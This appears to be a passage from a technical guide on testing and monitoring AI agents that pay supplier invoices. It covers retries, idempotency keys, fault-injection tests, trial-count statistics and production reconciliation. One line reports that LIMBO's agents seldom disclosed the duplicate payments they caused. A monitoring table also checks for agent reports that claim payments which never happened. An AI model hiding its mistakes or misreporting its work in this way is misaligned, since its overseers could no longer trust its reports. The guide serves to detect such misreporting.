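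For invoice 1042, *x* and ℓ should both be 1. If the agent pays twice and recovers one payment, *x* is 2 and ℓ is 1. If it never recovers the extra payment, both are 2, and LIMBO still counts the task as a success.

The ledger can't detect a retry that was unsafe but lucky. RetryBench therefore also scores whether the evidence permitted the retry, under the rule given earlier. Applied to a payment that has timed out and doesn't appear in a lookup, its scoring looks like this:

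| Decision | Retry permitted? | First request lost | First request still in flight | Already paid, lookup out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | Yes | One payment, resolved | One payment, resolved | One payment, resolved |
| Retry with a changed key | No | One payment, resolved | Two payments | Two payments |
| Wait or leave unresolved | Not a retry | No payment, unresolved | One payment, unresolved | One payment, unresolved |
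| Stop and report completion | Not a retry | No payment, wrong report | One payment, resolved | One payment, resolved |

The separate scores reveal differences in GPT-5.6 Luna's results that a single score could hide. Liu and colleagues took the 40 decisions Luna made when the prompt called the useless key a "candidate recovery key" and replayed them in all three worlds. Of the 120 replays, 41 ended in the correct, resolved state, but 11 of those 41 came from retries that the evidence didn't permit. Neither of the other two descriptions of the key led to any duplicates, so a count of duplicates alone would rate them the same, even though Luna completed the recovery far more often with one than with the other.

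The last row of the table is too lenient for payments. RetryBench checks the ledger and the recovery status but not whether the agent had grounds to say the operation was complete. A test for invoice 1042 should fail if the agent reports that the supplier has the money while the operation record is still unconfirmed.

Simple scripted agents are useful for checking the tests themselves before using a model. In Li's checks, an agent that always resent the request produced duplicates only where the first request had taken effect. An agent that first looked for the effect failed only on late commits, and one that reused its key was correct in every case. Gopnal Swamy (2026) also used scripted agents in *IdempotencyBench*, which counts effects in a hidden ledger under several retry schemes. As Li reports, Gopnal Swamy argues that exactly-once behaviour depends on the software that executes the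 calls rather than on prompting, and that keys help only if they stay the same across retries. Scripted agents can test that software, but they can't show how often a real model would change a key.

### Tests for the $500 payment

The tests below assume the retry policy described earlier, a service that keeps idempotency keys for 24 hours, and an approval that is valid for 15 minutes. Where the first request might or might not have taken effect, the test should run once for each case.

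| Test | How to cause it | What trusted code should do | Payments in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost reply | Forward the request and discard the reply | Resend with the same key and save the original payment number | One |
| Late commit | Hold the first request until after the retry | Resend with the same key | One, whichever copy arrives first |
| Redelivery | Forward the first request twice | Nothing extra, because both copies have the same key | One |
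| Changed key | Make the model call the tool again with a new key and a reworded memo | Discard the new key and return the existing operation's state | One |
| Crash after sending | Kill the process before it saves the reply | Find the operation in `sending` and resend with the stored key, without resetting the attempt count | One |
| Expired approval | Restart the process after the approval expires | Read back, then ask for a renewal if the payment isn't there, and keep the key | One if the first request paid, otherwise none until renewal |
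| Changed amount | Ask for $450 while the $500 outcome is unknown | Send nothing until it has resolved the $500 attempt | No $450 payment |
| Expired key | Move the clock past 24 hours with the outcome still unknown | Read back or ask a person, without resending under any key | The same as before the clock moved |

Some expected results change if the service doesn't accept idempotency keys. After a late commit, trusted code should leave the payment unconfirmed until a read-back is conclusive. Trusted code can't prevent redelivery from causing a duplicate payment, so the test should check that the code detects the second payment and alerts someone.

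The expired-key test should use the actual service's retention period. Fluz's *Idempotency Requests* describes a payment interface that recognises repeated keys for only ten minutes. The retry policy for invoice 1042 also allows ten minutes, which would leave no margin for a slightly late request.

Another test should start two calls for the same invoice at the same moment. Mansoor and colleagues warn that checking before a retry leaves a small window in which concurrent retries can still duplicate an effect. AWS recommends preventing this with a conditional write, which `get_or_create` performs in the code for invoice 1042. The test should end with one operation record and one payment.

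Another test should make trusted code's own storage fail. Xu caused errors while the system was saving its evidence of a result, and 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved because the system doesn't mark an action complete without that evidence. Leaving a payment unresolved is better than guessing its result, but the test should confirm that someone gets an alert.

The suite also needs runs without faults and runs that should make two separate $500 payments, because code that never sends anything would otherwise pass many of the duplicate checks.

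### How many trials are enough

Suppose the system goes through 300 independent trials with a fault and produces no duplicates. This doesn't show that the duplicate rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The rate could therefore still be about 1%. For *n* trials without a duplicate, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

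| Independent trials, no duplicates | Upper limit on the rate | Duplicates per 10,000 faults at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A small test can easily miss a rare error. If one faulted payment in 1,000 produces a duplicate, 300 trials have only a 26% chance of producing a duplicate.

These rates apply only to payments that encounter a fault. If a company makes 10,000 payments a month and 0.1% of them time out, it has ten timeouts a month. At the 1% limit, it would expect one duplicate every ten months. That may be tolerable for $500 invoices, but if each payment were $5 million, duplicates would average $500,000 a month. An outage would be worse because far more payments would time out at once.

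Real trials are seldom independent, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Li adjusts for this with an effective sample size:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the average number of runs per task template and ρ measures how similar the outcomes are within one template. For example, 300 runs spread evenly over 12 templates give *m* = 25. If ρ is 0.1, those runs are equivalent to about 88 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 1% to just over 3%. In LIMBO, GPT-6 Astra produced no duplicates in roughly 200 runs where a read-back could show whether the original call had taken effect, but its 95% interval extended to 9%, compared with just under 2% if the runs had been independent.

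A large number of trials can be misleading when they come from only a few cases. In Xu's study, the full system produced no duplicates in 100 pairs with lost or delayed replies, while a simpler version produced 66. Treating the pairs as independent gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹, but they came from only 12 cases. The full system did better in eight of these and tied in four. A rough test on the cases gave a p-value of 0.008, or about 0.10 after a correction for multiple comparisons. UndoBench has the same limitation, since its thousands of runs come from 12 workflows.

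Running more varied tasks therefore helps more than repeating the same ones. Trusted code doesn't need random sampling in the same way, because a developer can list its cases. If the first request has five possible outcomes, the approval and the key can each be valid or expired, and the amount can be changed or unchanged, there are 40 combinations. A test program can run all of them after every code change, without calling a model.

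For operations that are rare but very costly, a team cannot afford to run enough trials with a model to show that the duplicate rate is low enough. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million independent trials. The team has to rely instead on a service that enforces idempotency keys, trusted code that passes every listed case, and a limit on how much money one mistake can move.

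### What to watch in production

Tests can't show how often real replies go missing or whether a service has changed its behaviour, so trusted code should log every attempt with its operation identifier, attempt number, idempotency key, request digest, approval, sending time and result. It should also count ambiguous outcomes, because otherwise you can't tell whether two duplicates came from ten timeouts or 10,000.

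| Measure | Expected value for supplier payments | What a different value may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per operation | One to four | Another layer is retrying |
| Keys reused with different arguments | Zero | Trusted code rebuilt a request, or two operations share a key |
| Unresolved operations, by age | None close to 24 hours old | Read-backs are failing, or nobody is answering |
| Approvals used after expiry | Zero | Some route to the service skips the check |
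| Agent reports that disagree with the ledger | Zero | The agent claimed a payment that didn't happen, or missed a duplicate |

The attempt count should come from a proxy or the service's own request log where possible, because a count in the tool wrapper doesn't include silent retries by the underlying client.

The average age of unresolved payments is not very useful, because hundreds of recent timeouts can hide one payment from yesterday. An alert when any payment has been unresolved for 12 hours would leave time to investigate before its idempotency key expires. The approval check should compare the time of every attempt, not just the first, with `expires_at`.

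In production there is no hidden ledger, so the nearest substitute is the payment service's list of payments or the company's bank statement. A separate program should fetch it every day and compare it with the operation records. Xu's outcome definitions distinguish three mismatches:

| Mismatch | What the comparison finds | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate effect | Two payments for one operation | Confirm both, then recover one |
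| Orphaned effect | A payment, but no final state in the operation record | Record the payment and block any retry |
| Lost effect | A confirmed operation, but no payment | Stop relying on the record and find out why it was wrong |

The program should also compare the agent's final report with the same list, because LIMBO's agents seldom disclosed the duplicates they caused. If the report lists one $500 payment for invoice 1042 and the bank statement shows two, the program should alert the team the same day.
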